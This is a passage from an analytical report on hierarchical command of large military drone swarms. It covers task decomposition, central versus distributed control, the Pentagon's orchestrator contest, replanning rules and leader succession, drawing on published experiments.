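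Tiers also reduce the amount of planning. A single controller of 1,000 drones has to keep 499,500 pairs apart. In the three-level hierarchy, each of the 111 controllers has 45 pairs, for a total of 4,995, a hundredth as many. The total is smaller because the controllers ignore nearly every pair of drones in different groups, though those drones can still collide.

### What layers gained in a strategy game

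The strategy-game software that Scharre describes divides its work this way, into strategic, operational and squad layers. *Hierarchical Adversarial Search Applied to Real-Time Strategy Games* (Stanescu, Barriga and Buro, 2014) uses a simulator of battles from the game StarCraft to measure the gains from a similar design. It compares this design to "the chain of command employed by the military".

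In the design, the top layer chooses objectives, such as defending a base. The middle layer splits the army into groups and gives each an objective, and the bottom layer works out the moves of individual units. The implemented version has only the lower two layers, and its objectives, destroying the enemy's bases and defending one's own, were fixed by hand.

The middle layer starts with an auction. The software calculates a bid for each unit on each objective, based on the unit's distance from the objective and the damage it would probably inflict and suffer. It assigns the highest bidders to an objective until it estimates an 80% chance of success, then moves on to the next. It does the same for the enemy, tests the opposing plans against each other in fast simulations, and keeps the plan with the best outcome. The bottom layer then searches for good moves in each group's fight separately.

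Separate searches for each group take much less computation. If each of 72 units had only two possible moves, a planner for the whole army would face 2^72 combinations, about five billion trillion. Planning separately for three groups of 24 would involve about 50 million combinations in total.

Stanescu and colleagues gave every program 40 milliseconds per move and staged 60 battles at each army size. With 12 units a side, the layered program tied with Alpha-Beta and UCT, two standard methods that searched the whole battle at once. It won more than 90% of battles against them with 48 units a side and 98% with 72. Against Portfolio Search, a method designed for large battles, the layered program did worse in the smaller battles and came out ahead only with 72 units a side.

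The 98% overstates the advantage. In another test with 72 units a side, the layered program used Alpha-Beta for its bottom layer and played against plain Alpha-Beta, which was given more computing time. The layered program still won when its opponent had twice as much time, but lost when it had three times as much. The test had only ten games per setting, all on one map, but it suggests that adding the layers helped more than doubling the computing time would have, and less than tripling it.

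The program also treated the groups as independent, so whenever units from different fights came within range of each other, the plan became invalid and the middle layer had to start again. The maps had no obstacles, and a crowded battlefield would probably force restarts more often.

All the layers ran on one processor with a complete view of the battle, so the gain came from dividing the planning problem, not from distributing controllers across the battlefield. A drone fleet's controller could also plan in layers on a single computer and send every drone its task directly. The case for putting intermediate controllers in the air therefore has to rest on communication, or on what happens when the central computer can't keep up.

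### Where a single controller slows down

Hu, Bruno and colleagues compared a central controller with drones that chose their own tasks in *To Centralize or Not to Centralize* (2018). They tested both approaches on 12 small Parrot drones and a cluster of ten servers, then in a simulator they had checked against the real drones. The tasks included flying routes and recognising people and buildings. The central controller checked every free drone's sensors, location and battery before assigning a task. In the distributed version, each drone took the first task it was equipped to do from a shared list.

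With 12 drones, the central controller assigned tasks about as quickly as the distributed version and made better choices. With 1,000 simulated drones, its choices were still better, but assigning a task sometimes took longer than doing it. In swarms of 10,000 or more, most tasks were subject to long delays. The distributed version's delay hardly changed between 12 and 1,000 drones.

A faster radio alone would not fix this, because messages accounted for 34% of the time, while checking the state of the swarm and choosing drones took up the other 66%. Hu and colleagues estimated that faster networking and several schedulers working in parallel could make central control viable for large swarms. Such a system is a serious alternative to tiers, at least where drones have a good link to a data centre.

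Most surprisingly, central control coped better than distributed control with lost connections. Hu and colleagues repeatedly cut off a random 10% of the drones for short periods. The central controller detected the missing drones and reassigned their tasks. Under distributed control, completed tasks took 56% longer on average than under central control, and 18% of tasks were never finished. Scharre and many others expect decentralised swarms to cope better with disruption.

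Both can be right. Hu and colleagues' distributed drones did not communicate with one another, so no drone could take over from a neighbour, and they still took their tasks from a list on the central servers. The central controller could always reach the other 90% of the swarm. The experiment is good evidence about scattered failures but poor evidence about jamming, because an enemy who jammed the whole area would leave the controller with no drones to reassign tasks to.

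It also didn't include a hierarchy. Hu and colleagues mention that a central controller could treat groups of drones as single units, but they studied the two extremes instead. Their results therefore establish the problem tiers are meant to solve, but not whether tiers solve it.

*Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review of research on very small drones, describes the same bottleneck. In a centrally controlled swarm, delay grows in proportion to the number of drones. A system called Crazyswarm coordinated up to 49 drones this way. The review describes the delay as constant when drones communicate only with their neighbours, but that can only be true of local exchanges, because a message from one end of the swarm still has to pass from drone to drone to reach the other.

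### Different structures at different levels

A swarm, like the game software, can use different structures at different levels. Scharre suggests a flock at the bottom, central software agents above it and people at the top.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-inspired Integrated Networking and Control for Large-Scale Swarm*, use flocking at the top tier instead. They divided a simulated swarm of more than 1,000 drones into groups. Within each group, the drones follow a leader, as pigeons do. The groups themselves move like starlings, each reacting to the groups nearby, and no controller directs them all. Ordinary members use a short-range radio channel, and each group has a head with a second, long-range channel to the other heads.

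This arrangement cut communication overhead by 70.5% on average. Lin and colleagues also packed the flight information into messages that the network needed anyway, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of tiers alone. Their simulation was also simple, treating each drone as a point moving on a flat plane.

Cost is another reason to mix a few capable robots with many simple ones. Varadharajan, Dyanatkar and Beltrame (2022) did this in *Hierarchical Control of Smart Particle Swarms*, calling the capable robots guides and the simple ones workers. The guides have the mission information and the expensive sensors. They negotiate to divide up positions around the swarm, then push the workers into shape and herd them to the destination. The workers only keep their distances from each other and from the guides.

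The guides can also change the workers' settings, such as how closely they pack together. In simulations with 5,000 workers, such a change took just under 3.5 seconds to spread from one guide and about 1.5 seconds from four. But more guides can also delay the swarm, because they move from one stage to the next only when the slowest guide is ready.

In both experiments, a leader or guide determines where the other robots go and how they space themselves, but it doesn't give them missions to divide among subordinates. The experiments are evidence that two-level control can scale to thousands of robots, at least in simulation, but they provide little evidence about recursive delegation.

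### A language model that switches between structures

Scharre thought the best swarm would change its structure during a mission, using bandwidth when it was available and otherwise deciding locally. *Human-LLM Synergy in Context-Aware Adaptive Architecture for Scalable Drone Swarm Operation* (Sadik, Ashfaq and colleagues, 2025) proposes leaving this choice to a large language model. A human operator gives the swarm a task, such as searching for survivors after a disaster. The model then selects central, hierarchical or holonic control based on the size of the swarm, the quality of its links, the risk of failures and the drones' batteries. Under holonic control, a term from manufacturing, drones form teams among themselves. If the model later switches to another kind of control, it notifies the operator.

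Sadik and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation that added two drones per round, each with 700 units of energy, and removed drones whose batteries ran out. Three formulas set how much energy each drone in a swarm of N used per round:

- 10 + 5N under central control
- 10 + 3√N in a hierarchy
- 11 under holonic control

When setting up the simulation, they also assumed that drones in a hierarchy could communicate only once there were 14 of them and that holonic drones needed 42, so these thresholds are not findings.

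The centrally controlled swarm levelled off at 14 drones, the hierarchy at 44 and the holonic swarm at 126. The swarm that switched structures also reached 126, and its drones could communicate from the start.

The formulas alone give almost the same answers as the simulation. Two new drones bring 1,400 units of energy per round, so a swarm stops growing when it uses 1,400 units per round. Solving for N gives about 16 drones under central control, 46 in a hierarchy and 127 under holonic control. The simulation's results therefore mostly follow from its assumptions about how the energy used for communication grows, and finding out whether hierarchies do better would require measuring that energy use on real drones.

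The comparison of energy use is weaker still, because every swarm, whatever its structure, uses about 1,400 units per round once it stops growing. The three fixed structures had medians between 1,331 and 1,400. The switching swarm had a lower median of 1,036, perhaps because it took longer to reach full size.

It is also unclear what the language model added. A rule that switched to a hierarchy at 14 drones and to holonic control at 42 would probably have done as well here, and Sadik and colleagues compared the model only with swarms that never switched structure.

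*Trade-offs of Dynamic Control Structure in Human-swarm Systems* (2024) tested an adjustable degree of centralisation on an environmental monitoring task. Swarms that centralised too quickly could get stuck with a poor solution because they had not yet gathered enough information about their surroundings. The robots also had to exchange more and larger messages when control was adjustable.

### Bottlenecks, delay and controllers worth attacking

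Every mid-level controller is a possible bottleneck, because orders and reports must pass through it. Sadik and colleagues include hierarchies among their recommended options, but concede that hierarchies bring more network traffic, longer delays and several points of failure where central control has one. *Designing for Doctrine Decentralized Execution in Unmanned Swarms*, a military article, objects more broadly to designs with a centralised flow of data. It warns that aircraft that constantly exchange information can become too reliant on what they receive. A hierarchy that sends everything upwards before anyone acts would have the same weakness.

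Tiers don't automatically make a swarm harder to break either. Suppose each controller has an independent 5% chance of failing. Under a single controller, a drone has a 95% chance of staying in touch with the top. With three levels, all three controllers above the drone must work, so the chance falls to about 86%. On average, 143 of 1,000 drones would be cut off instead of 50.

The hierarchy does better only if the group controllers can carry on without orders from above. Each drone then depends only on its own group controller, and the average loss returns to 50 drones. A swarm with a single controller loses all 1,000 drones one time in twenty, while a swarm with 100 independent group controllers loses a few groups nearly every time but almost never loses them all. A hierarchy's resilience therefore depends on how much its lower controllers may decide alone, but giving them more freedom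 also makes the swarm harder for a human to supervise.

An enemy will try to destroy the drones that matter most. In the three-level example, destroying a group controller cuts off 10 drones, destroying one a level up cuts off 100, and destroying the top controller cuts off the whole swarm. Controllers may also be easy to find. In Lin and colleagues' design, only the group heads transmit on the long-range channel, so an enemy with a suitable receiver could look for that signal. Designers can name successors for lost controllers, as Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out, but only drones with the necessary equipment can take over.

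A swarm can avoid most of these problems by having no intermediate controllers. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe ensemble-level control, in which a human broadcasts one command to the whole swarm and the drones coordinate with each other to carry it out. No drone is much more valuable than another, and the order doesn't pass through several levels. But the human is less able to predict what particular drones will do.

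That may well be the better design for a thousand identical drones searching a field. The case for tiers is stronger when the drones differ. In Hu and colleagues' simulation of 1,000 drones, mixing their sensors, batteries and processors made the central controller considerably slower, because it took longer to find a suitable drone for each task. If the drones were already grouped by type, a fleet controller could send a search task to the group with cameras and let that group's controller choose the drone.

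## How is a commander's order turned into tasks for groups of drones?

Turning an order into tasks for drones takes seven steps. A person or machine interprets the order, checks whether it is feasible, divides it into tasks, assigns tasks to each group, divides each group's tasks among its drones, reports upward, and replans when things change. Engineers have tested most of the later steps on real robots. There is much less public evidence about the first step, because until recently a person nearly always did it.

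### One order, from a sentence to 24 drones

Suppose an officer gives a fleet controller this order: "Search the coast from the harbour to the lighthouse tonight, and don't let a small boat land unseen." That stretch is 60 kilometres long. The fleet controller has three groups of eight camera drones, each with its own controller.

The fleet controller can't plan with the word "unseen", so it has to turn it into a number. It might assume that a crew needs at least six minutes to land and get off the beach, so no point on the shore may go unwatched for longer than that. The officer never mentioned six minutes, and she might have said three if asked, or been thinking only of the beaches. In *Team Players*, an article about giving spoken orders to uncrewed vessels, Strachan considers such assumptions a serious risk of using large language models for this job, because robots need precise tasks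 and the models tend to fill gaps in what people tell them. Human subordinates also fill gaps with assumptions, which is why it helped that Sherman restated Grant's purpose in his own words. A fleet controller could likewise show the officer its six-minute limit before any drone takes off.

The fleet controller then checks whether it has enough drones. If each drone flies back and forth along its own stretch of coast at 60 kilometres an hour, it covers a kilometre a minute. Each end of the stretch goes unwatched for the length of a round trip, so the longest gap in minutes is twice the length of the stretch in kilometres. A limit of six minutes therefore allows three kilometres per drone, and the whole coast needs 20 drones. The controller has 24, so it can carry out the order. A real controller would also have to check batteries, weather and radio coverage. With only 15 drones, the gaps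 would grow to eight minutes, and the controller would have to either report the shortfall to the officer or run the worse patrol without reporting it.

Some orders can't be carried out because their parts conflict. To illustrate what the Pentagon wants from its new control software, AI Spectrum India gives the example of an order to scan a coast, prioritize fast craft, keep radio silence, avoid a certain zone and report back within minutes. Drones that keep radio silence can't report by radio within minutes, so a human subordinate given this order would probably ask which instruction to drop.

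The fleet controller can divide the search by time or by place. If it divides by time, each group patrols the whole coast for a third of the night while the other two recharge, but each of its eight drones has to cover 7.5 kilometres, which leaves gaps of 15 minutes. The controller therefore divides by place and gives each group a 20-kilometre sector. A coast is unusually easy to divide, because a drone at the harbour doesn't need to know what a drone at the lighthouse is doing. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Seiwert and colleagues, 2023) mentions a task that is much harder to divide, in which two vehicles push a box from its corners and the operator has to keep switching between them to keep it straight.

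The three groups are identical, so the fleet controller assigns each one the nearest sector. If only one group had thermal cameras, the controller would have to weigh equipment against distance, and could hold an auction like the one in the StarCraft program. The fleet controller sends each group controller a sector, the six-minute limit and a list of what to report. Each group controller then divides its 20 kilometres into eight stretches of 2.5 kilometres, which reduces the longest gap to five minutes. The fleet controller has no information about which drone flies where, just as the colonel's order did not mention the culvert.

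Each group controller condenses eight video streams into a few facts for the fleet controller, such as "sector covered, longest gap five minutes, no boats". This saves bandwidth but limits what the fleet controller can decide. If the report left out the longest gap, a group could lose several drones and still truthfully report its sector as covered, so the fleet controller would have no reason to send help.

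### OFFSET and RISE: a person picks the tactic

In DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme, an operator interpreted the order and chose tactics to achieve the mission, and software worked out most of the rest. The programme broke a mission down into tactics, primitives and algorithms. A tactic for seizing a building might be to surround it. Primitives are the simple actions that make up the tactic, such as flying to a point or watching a door. Algorithms are the calculations behind those actions, such as finding a route around a wall. On the coast, the officer would have chosen a search tactic and marked the area herself, so no machine would have had to guess what she meant by "unseen".

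Taranta and colleagues at the defence company Northrop Grumman built one of the systems in this programme, the Rapid Integration Swarming Ecosystem (RISE). An operator commands the swarm with gestures on a laptop, a touchscreen or a virtual-reality headset. People can put together new tactics without knowing how to program robots. As with a sports team's playbook, they work out the tactics beforehand and then only have to choose one.

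Northrop Grumman's team maintained more than 250 small air and ground robots and tested RISE in mock battles at five military ranges over four years. In the last of these, in November 2021, one person controlled 84 aircraft and 90 ground vehicles. This is good evidence that software can turn a tactic into movements for well over a hundred real robots outside a laboratory. It is weaker evidence of how the software would perform in combat, and the people who reported the results had built the system.

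RISE also shows how much replanning depends on lower-level details such as networking and software. CCAST, a rival system from the same programme, used the same three layers, but its robots communicated through fixed access points. Two robots side by side could not warn each other of a collision unless both had a working link to an access point, and buildings often blocked those links. RISE let robots communicate directly and relay messages. ROS2swarm, another system with similar layers, could not switch tactics without restarting the robots' software.

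The OFFSET layers describe the same behavior at different levels of detail, so tactics don't command primitives as a battalion commands companies. Similarly, a soldier who decides to cross a street doesn't delegate the walking to her feet. The delegation would be recursive if software gave three group controllers a mission each and let them pick their own tactics, but RISE was designed for one person to command a swarm as a whole.

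### AMASS and the need for a common language

A fleet controller that directs several groups must also handle drones from different makers, which accept different commands. If five kinds of fleet controller have to work with ten kinds of swarm, engineers need 50 translators, one for each pair. With a common language they need only 15, one for each kind of controller and each kind of swarm, and the difference grows with every new kind of swarm.

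DARPA's AMASS (Autonomous Multi-Domain Adaptive Swarms-of-Swarms) programme was meant to provide such a language for commanding swarms of many types, in the air, on land and at sea, across a whole theatre of war. Of the four designs, it is the closest to a true swarm of swarms, but it also has the least public evidence. DARPA does not seem to have published any test results, so AMASS is best treated as a proposal.

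A common language for swarms would need fixed definitions. Armies define their terms and teach them to every officer to avoid misunderstandings. Without shared definitions, one swarm's software might treat "search" as a single pass and another's as a continuous watch. On the coast, a group of the first kind would fly along its sector once, report that it had finished and go home, even if the commander wanted a continuous watch. The language would also need a way for a group controller to reply that it can't do what the fleet controller has asked. CETC's admission that air, ground and sea drones still coordinate poorly suggests that getting different groups to work together is difficult in practice, whatever language they use.

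### H-OODA and loops inside loops

John Boyd, a U.S. Air Force colonel, described decision-making as a loop in which a fighter observes, orients himself, decides and acts, then observes the result. *Hierarchical Observe-Orient-Decide-Act Enabled UAV Swarms in Uncertain Environments* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes running this loop at three levels at once, a design called H-OODA. Each swarm runs its own loop, an "edge" level runs one for a region containing several swarms, and a "cloud" level runs one for all the swarms.

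In their main example, a swarm that detects radio interference can respond at once without waiting for permission. It also reports to the edge level, which combines reports from all the swarms in the region, adjusts its settings and sends the changes to the swarms and the cloud. The cloud level then revises the overall frequency plan and sends it back down. Higher levels draw on more information than a single swarm has, but respond more slowly. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the cloud level adds delay because it processes data in batches, and expect that predicting and storing some results in advance would reduce this delay.

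In this example, the upper levels mostly share information and adjust settings rather than assigning missions to a swarm, though the same arrangement could be used for that too. The design also separates the planning software from any particular machine, so the three levels could move between computers as needed.

Jia and colleagues tested the idea only in simulation. Fifteen drones searched for moving targets in a square 100 metres on each side, and the team averaged the results of 10,000 runs. The three-level version found targets faster and more often than the two-level version, which did better than the single-level version. But drones in the single-level version relied on their own sensors alone, while the cloud level provided a wider view. The improvement may have come from sharing information, which a single central controller could also do. Comparing H-OODA with a central controller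 that saw everything would have isolated the effect of the levels. Fifteen drones in such a small area can also hardly represent several swarms.

A second experiment found that running the loop more times, from one to eight, reduced errors and improved service, a measure based on delay, energy and bandwidth. These loops are described as "deeper", but depth here means the number of runs, so the result does not support adding more tiers.

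### What the Pentagon wants from its orchestrator

The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is meant to automate the step that OFFSET left to the operator. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, launched it with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group on 13 January 2026, as a contest with up to $100 million in prizes. DIU (2026) asked for software that would translate a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for vehicles of any make. Earlier Navy trials were much less ambitious. One used about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres and another flew drones through choreographed ones, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026).

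Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* describes the guidance for companies in the most detail, and NextGen Defense adds some technical conditions. The main requirements were:

- An ordinary service member can command a mixed group of air, ground and water vehicles in plain English.
- The software coordinates the whole fleet in real time, within constraints that the operator sets.
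- It works on existing vehicles with little modification, and companies supply no vehicles of their own.
- It keeps working when communications are intermittent, and may eventually have to run without access to the cloud.
- It shows the operator realistically which communications are available and what the vehicles are doing autonomously.

AI Spectrum India also lists a universal command format, logs for later review, and "platform playbooks" from which the software selects actions. If that is right, the orchestrator would choose the plays, as a human operator did in RISE.

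The sample orders vary greatly in how much they leave to the software. One tells it to place craft 1 to 5 in "echelon left", a slanting formation, which needs almost no interpretation. Another tells the vehicles to hold position, save battery and wait for further orders unless a threat crosses a certain line, which requires a judgement about what counts as a threat. A third, quoted by Strachan, is to shadow a vessel at 20 kilometres while avoiding radar exposure. If the only way to keep the vessel in range leads past a radar, the software has to choose between following the vessel and avoiding exposure.

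DIU's idea of intent is also narrower than the U.S. Army's. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said that operators should be able to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". His list doesn't include the purpose of the operation, which was how the lieutenant colonel knew to cover the ford when the bridge no longer mattered. An operator could still state the purpose in plain English, but the software would have to use it, and testing whether it does is harder than testing whether five boats have formed a line.

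### Operating when no human can be reached

The requirement to operate with patchy communications has the largest consequences for command. Breaking Defense points out that jamming or terrain may stop the orchestrator from reaching a human, and that it should adapt its plan to new information without stopping to ask for instructions. While cut off, it would choose tasks for vehicles without anyone confirming them, and so meet two of the three conditions for recursive delegation. Meeting the third would depend on whether the fleet contained groups with their own controllers, which DIU did not specify.

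Donovan also said that the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why, but that is impossible without a working link. At best, the operator would know what the vehicles were doing at last contact and what rules they were following. The guidance is more realistic, because it tells companies to prevent "false assumptions of control". On the coast, this might mean showing on the officer's screen that a sector has been out of contact for nine minutes, instead of leaving eight reassuring green dots at the drones' last known positions.

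### From the contest to the announcement of November 2026

Much of the technology existed before the contest. Strachan mentions a U.S. Army system that infers a soldier's intent from speech, university projects that turn sentences into missions for underwater vehicles, and commercial software such as Anduril's Lattice, which lets operators give autonomous systems high-level tasks. Breaking Defense reports that the company Primordial says it has field-tested voice-operated drones with Army special operators. The contest asked companies to combine such abilities across a mixed fleet.

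The contest was supposed to move quickly. Applications closed on 25 January, and selected companies had to be ready to start testing within ten days. The Decoder describes six months of competition in five phases, from software to real-world tests. The later phases would cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", according to DroneDJ (2026). Companies that failed a phase would drop out.

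OpenAI worked with two of the defence companies selected for the Pentagon's drone swarm contest. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said its technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not run the swarm or have authority over targets. That boundary is clear for an order to form a line, but for the order about a threat crossing a line, it depends on whether the translator passes on the word "threat" or turns it into a list of things to look for. Google withdrew from the contest on 11 February, although its submission had succeeded. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

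A small experiment from the same month shows how hard it can be to tell which steps a machine performed. On 8 January, in an event called Swarm Forge, a leader drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said that the leader would identify what to hit. Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator designated the targets and left the details of the attack to the software. Auterion is probably the better source on its own software, though it also has a reason to emphasise the human's role. In neither account do the attack drones give orders.

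On 19 November 2026 the Department of War announced that the orchestrator had "advanced" and that the department would publish the results when the contest was complete (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether they reduced operators' workload and could integrate different vehicles. Neither account names a winner or gives the number of vehicles involved, and no results appear to be public yet.

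The six-month contest began testing in early February and should have ended around August, so it was apparently running late. The department gave no reason. Live tests with boats and aircraft are often delayed, and the delay alone is little evidence of how well the software works. The most useful results would be how often the software misunderstood an order, whether the operator noticed, and what the software did after the testers cut the link. Without those results, the announcement shows that companies built orchestrators and the Pentagon tested them, but not that any of them can turn a commander's words into a good plan.

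### Which controller should replan?

In the coastal example, suppose one group loses three of its eight drones. Its controller can respond alone by spreading the five remaining drones over the same 20 kilometres, or four kilometres each. Alternatively, the fleet controller can redraw all three sectors to divide the 60 kilometres equally among the 21 drones left, at about 2.9 kilometres each. The depleted group then covers about 14 kilometres, and the other two cover about 23 each.

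The fleet controller can also leave the sectors unchanged and move drones between groups. If every group ends up with seven drones, each drone again has about 2.9 kilometres to cover. This is similar to a corps commander moving a battalion from one division to another. Moving drones works only if the depleted group's controller can command the ones it receives.

| Response | Stretch per drone | Longest gap | Drones with new stretches | Who decides |
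|---|---|---|---|---|
| None needed, before the loss | 2.5 km | 5 minutes | 0 | Nobody |
| Stretch the survivors | 4 km in one sector, 2.5 km in the others | 8 minutes in one sector, 5 in the others | 5 | Group controller |
| Redraw the sectors | About 2.9 km | About 5.7 minutes | 21 | Fleet controller |
| Move drones between groups | About 2.9 km | About 5.7 minutes | 21 | Fleet controller |

The fleet controller's solutions are clearly better at meeting the six-minute limit, because spreading out the surviving drones breaks it along a third of the coast. But spreading them out takes effect almost immediately, requires no contact with the fleet controller and leaves the other 16 drones undisturbed. Redrawing the sectors moves every drone. If the depleted group is at one end of the coast, some drones in the middle group have to move nearly six kilometres, which takes almost six minutes, and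 a boat could slip through in the meantime.

The arithmetic also gives every kilometre equal weight. Suppose the depleted sector is mostly cliffs where no boat can land. Spreading the surviving drones more thinly across it would then be better than redrawing the sectors, which would weaken the watch over the beaches to protect the cliffs. The group controller might make the right choice only because it has no authority over any other drones. The fleet controller might make the wrong one because it has no information about the cliffs. The officer who gave the order would immediately know which choice was right if asked.

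The best way to redistribute the drones also depends on why the three were lost. If they flew into a squall, an equal split is sensible. If someone shot them down, a boat may be about to land there, and a good commander might want to restore the depleted group to eight. That would leave 13 drones for the other 40 kilometres, or just under 3.1 kilometres each, with gaps of about six minutes and nine seconds. A fleet controller that strictly applied its six-minute limit would reject this plan for being nine seconds over, even though the controller itself had generated that limit.

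So choosing which controller replans also means choosing where to accept the risk of missing a boat. The risk is concentrated in one sector if the group controller replans, while the fleet controller spreads it along the whole coast or moves it to wherever it estimates a landing is least likely. The colonel made the same kind of decision when she put most of her artillery at the southern bridge.

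Designers can settle the matter in advance with a rule. For example, a group controller might replan alone as long as no drone's stretch exceeds three kilometres, and otherwise pass the problem to the fleet controller. With one drone lost, the seven survivors need to cover about 2.9 kilometres each, so the group handles it. With two lost, the survivors need to cover 3.3 kilometres each, so the fleet controller takes over. Whoever chose this technical setting also decided how much authority to delegate, perhaps months earlier and without having seen this coast. The limit also doesn't depend on who understands the situation best, which is the test Hill and Niemi would use.

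A sensible compromise is to let the group spread out its surviving drones at once and have the fleet controller improve the plan afterwards, much as H-OODA's swarms respond first and the higher levels adjust later. This still requires a rule for which plan takes priority. If the group loses a fourth drone after sending its report, the fleet controller will assign it 14 kilometres as if it still had five drones. The four survivors would have to cover about 3.6 kilometres each, with gaps of seven minutes. The group controller will have more recent information than the new plan reflects, so the designers must decide in advance whether it may depart from that plan or must follow it while reporting the loss.

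## Who takes over when a controller or a radio link is lost?

When a controller fails, another machine can take its place within seconds if it already holds a copy of the mission. Researchers have shown this with small teams of real robots and with larger numbers in simulation. A lost radio link is harder to deal with because the controller may still be working, and drones that have lost contact can't tell whether it has been jammed or destroyed.

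### Robots that build their own hierarchy

In the Self-organizing Nervous System (SoNS), the robots set up a hierarchy themselves, without anyone appointing controllers before the mission, and rebuild it when part of it breaks. *Self-organizing nervous systems for robot swarms* (Zhu, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) calls the robot at the top the "brain".

Every robot starts as the brain of its own one-robot hierarchy. It carries the same software as the others, the goals of the mission, and a map of the formation to build, which specifies where each robot belongs and which robots should be linked. When two robots come into view of each other, each tries to recruit the other, and they compare a number called quality. This number is random unless the designers define it, for example as the number of robots in the hierarchy. The robot with the lower number stops being a brain and becomes the "child"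 of the other robot, its "parent". It lets its parent supervise it and brings along any robots below it.

The preprint of the same work, *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (Zhu, Oguz and colleagues, 2024), explains how the plan travels down by recursive delegation. The brain divides its map and sends each child the piece that belongs below it. The child takes charge of that piece, recruits robots to fill it, divides it again and sends the parts to its own children.

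Robots exchange messages only with others nearby, so the brain of a large swarm has no direct contact with most of it. Sensor data pass up from child to parent, and instructions pass down from parent to child. Each link adds a small delay. Children also keep some discretion, because they weigh their instructions against what is around them. A robot told to go straight ahead can steer around a box, and one that detects an emergency can alert the whole swarm without waiting for the brain.

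A robot that loses its parent becomes a brain again and keeps the robots below it. If the brain fails, the nearest robot replaces it and continues with the same formation and goals. The successor needs no handover because it has carried the goals from the start and received any changes while the link still worked.

### Missions, failures and 250 simulated robots

Zhu and colleagues tested the design with small wheeled robots and quadcopters they had built. The wheeled robots relied on what the quadcopters above them could see. The four missions were to cross a field of obstacles, narrow the formation to fit between converging walls, choose the wider of two openings, and rescue a missing robot. The team ran each mission at least five times with eight real robots and 50 times in simulation with up to 65 robots, and the robots completed every trial.

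The two openings led the swarm to change leaders. A robot that had data on both sides of an opening left its parent and bid to become the brain, with its bid ranked by the opening's width. The swarm then reorganised around the robot that had first detected the wider opening. This is a simple version of Hill and Niemi's rule that whoever understands the situation best should decide, although the designers had defined "best" in advance.

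In the rescue mission, the brain ordered one robot to split off and search. Before leaving, that robot lowered its own quality so that its former hierarchy would recruit it again on its return. It then became the brain of a rescue team, found the missing robot, recruited it and led the team back. This passes the three-question test for recursive delegation, because one machine chose a task for another, which then directed others, and no human confirmed either step. But these robots could only move, and people had designed the goals and the range of possible behaviours in advance.

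The team then shut down single robots by remote control, including a brain, and another member of the hierarchy took over at once. When they shut down several of the eight robots, the group stayed together if it lost wheeled robots, but losing a quadcopter cut off some of the wheeled robots below it. The rest of the group continued in every trial in which at least one robot of each type still worked.

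In simulations with 65 robots, each robot, including the brain, had either a one-third or a two-thirds chance of failing. The survivors reorganised in all 100 trials. The brain should have failed in about half of them, so this is good evidence that succession works in simulation. Zhu and colleagues also switched off all wireless communication, or all vision, for up to 30 seconds. The swarm re-formed each time and never left more than three robots behind.

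Swarm size caused more trouble. Every simulated swarm of up to 125 robots formed a complete hierarchy within the time limit, but about 5% of trials with 126 to 219 robots failed to do so, as did about 20% of those with 220 to 250. The time limit for the largest swarms was 21 to 25 minutes. The team disregarded battery life in these simulations, but the real quadcopters' batteries limited missions to 15 minutes, so in at least a fifth of the largest trials, real drones would have had to land before the swarm finished organising itself. Replacing one failed brain should be much quicker, since most of the hierarchy stays in place.

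### The 2015 version, with robots joined together

The idea began with robots that physically attached themselves to one another. In *Virtual Nervous Systems for Self-Assembling Robots* (Mathews, Christensen and colleagues, 2015), ten robots assembled into two bodies, each with one brain that controlled all its wheels and lights. When the two bodies joined, one brain handed control to the other by sending a single message describing the robots in its body. Each robot kept a record of every robot below it in the hierarchy, so it could take over its own branch without first gathering that information.

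Mathews and colleagues then made a brain fail. Its three children detached and each became the brain of a smaller body, so the robots briefly had three brains. Two had to give up the role when the bodies merged into one again. The same probably happens in a SoNS when a brain with several children fails, since each child becomes a brain by default. The 2015 report was preliminary and gave no success rates, but it contained most of the later design. The main change was replacing the physical joints with wireless links, which are easier to form and to lose.

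### Succession by rank and the problem of two leaders

Designers can also set the order of succession before the mission. *MATE-BT* (Lee, Gi and colleagues, 2026) ranks the robots that are able to lead. The leader moves the team from one phase of the mission to the next and decides what kind of work each robot does, while the robots settle among themselves who takes which target. Every robot signals five times a second that it is working. If the others hear nothing from the leader for 2.5 seconds, the next in rank takes over.

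In a simulated firefighting and rescue mission with six robots, this handover took about 2.4 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting. The 2.5-second wait starts at the leader's last signal, which goes out on average a tenth of a second before the leader fails, so it ends about 2.4 seconds after the failure. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour would cover 40 metres in those 2.4 seconds. The team finished all 20 runs in which robots failed, but took 28% longer in one scenario and 45% longer in the other.

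Four real ground robots also continued after losing their leader. Their software ran on board, but central equipment carried their messages and supplied the targets' locations, so the experiment provides little evidence of whether they could operate without outside help.

A shorter timeout would speed up the succession but cause more false alarms. With a 2.5-second timeout, three seconds of jamming are enough to make part of the team replace a working leader. Lee and colleagues accept that a split network may have two leaders for a while. Once the parts reconnect, the robots settle on the highest-ranking one, which goes back through the mission from the first phase, checking whether each phase is complete.

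That works for fires, because the robots can observe whether a fire is out. It would be dangerous for a phase that leaves no trace, such as firing a single warning shot, because a leader that had been out of contact might order a second shot.

### What a successor inherits

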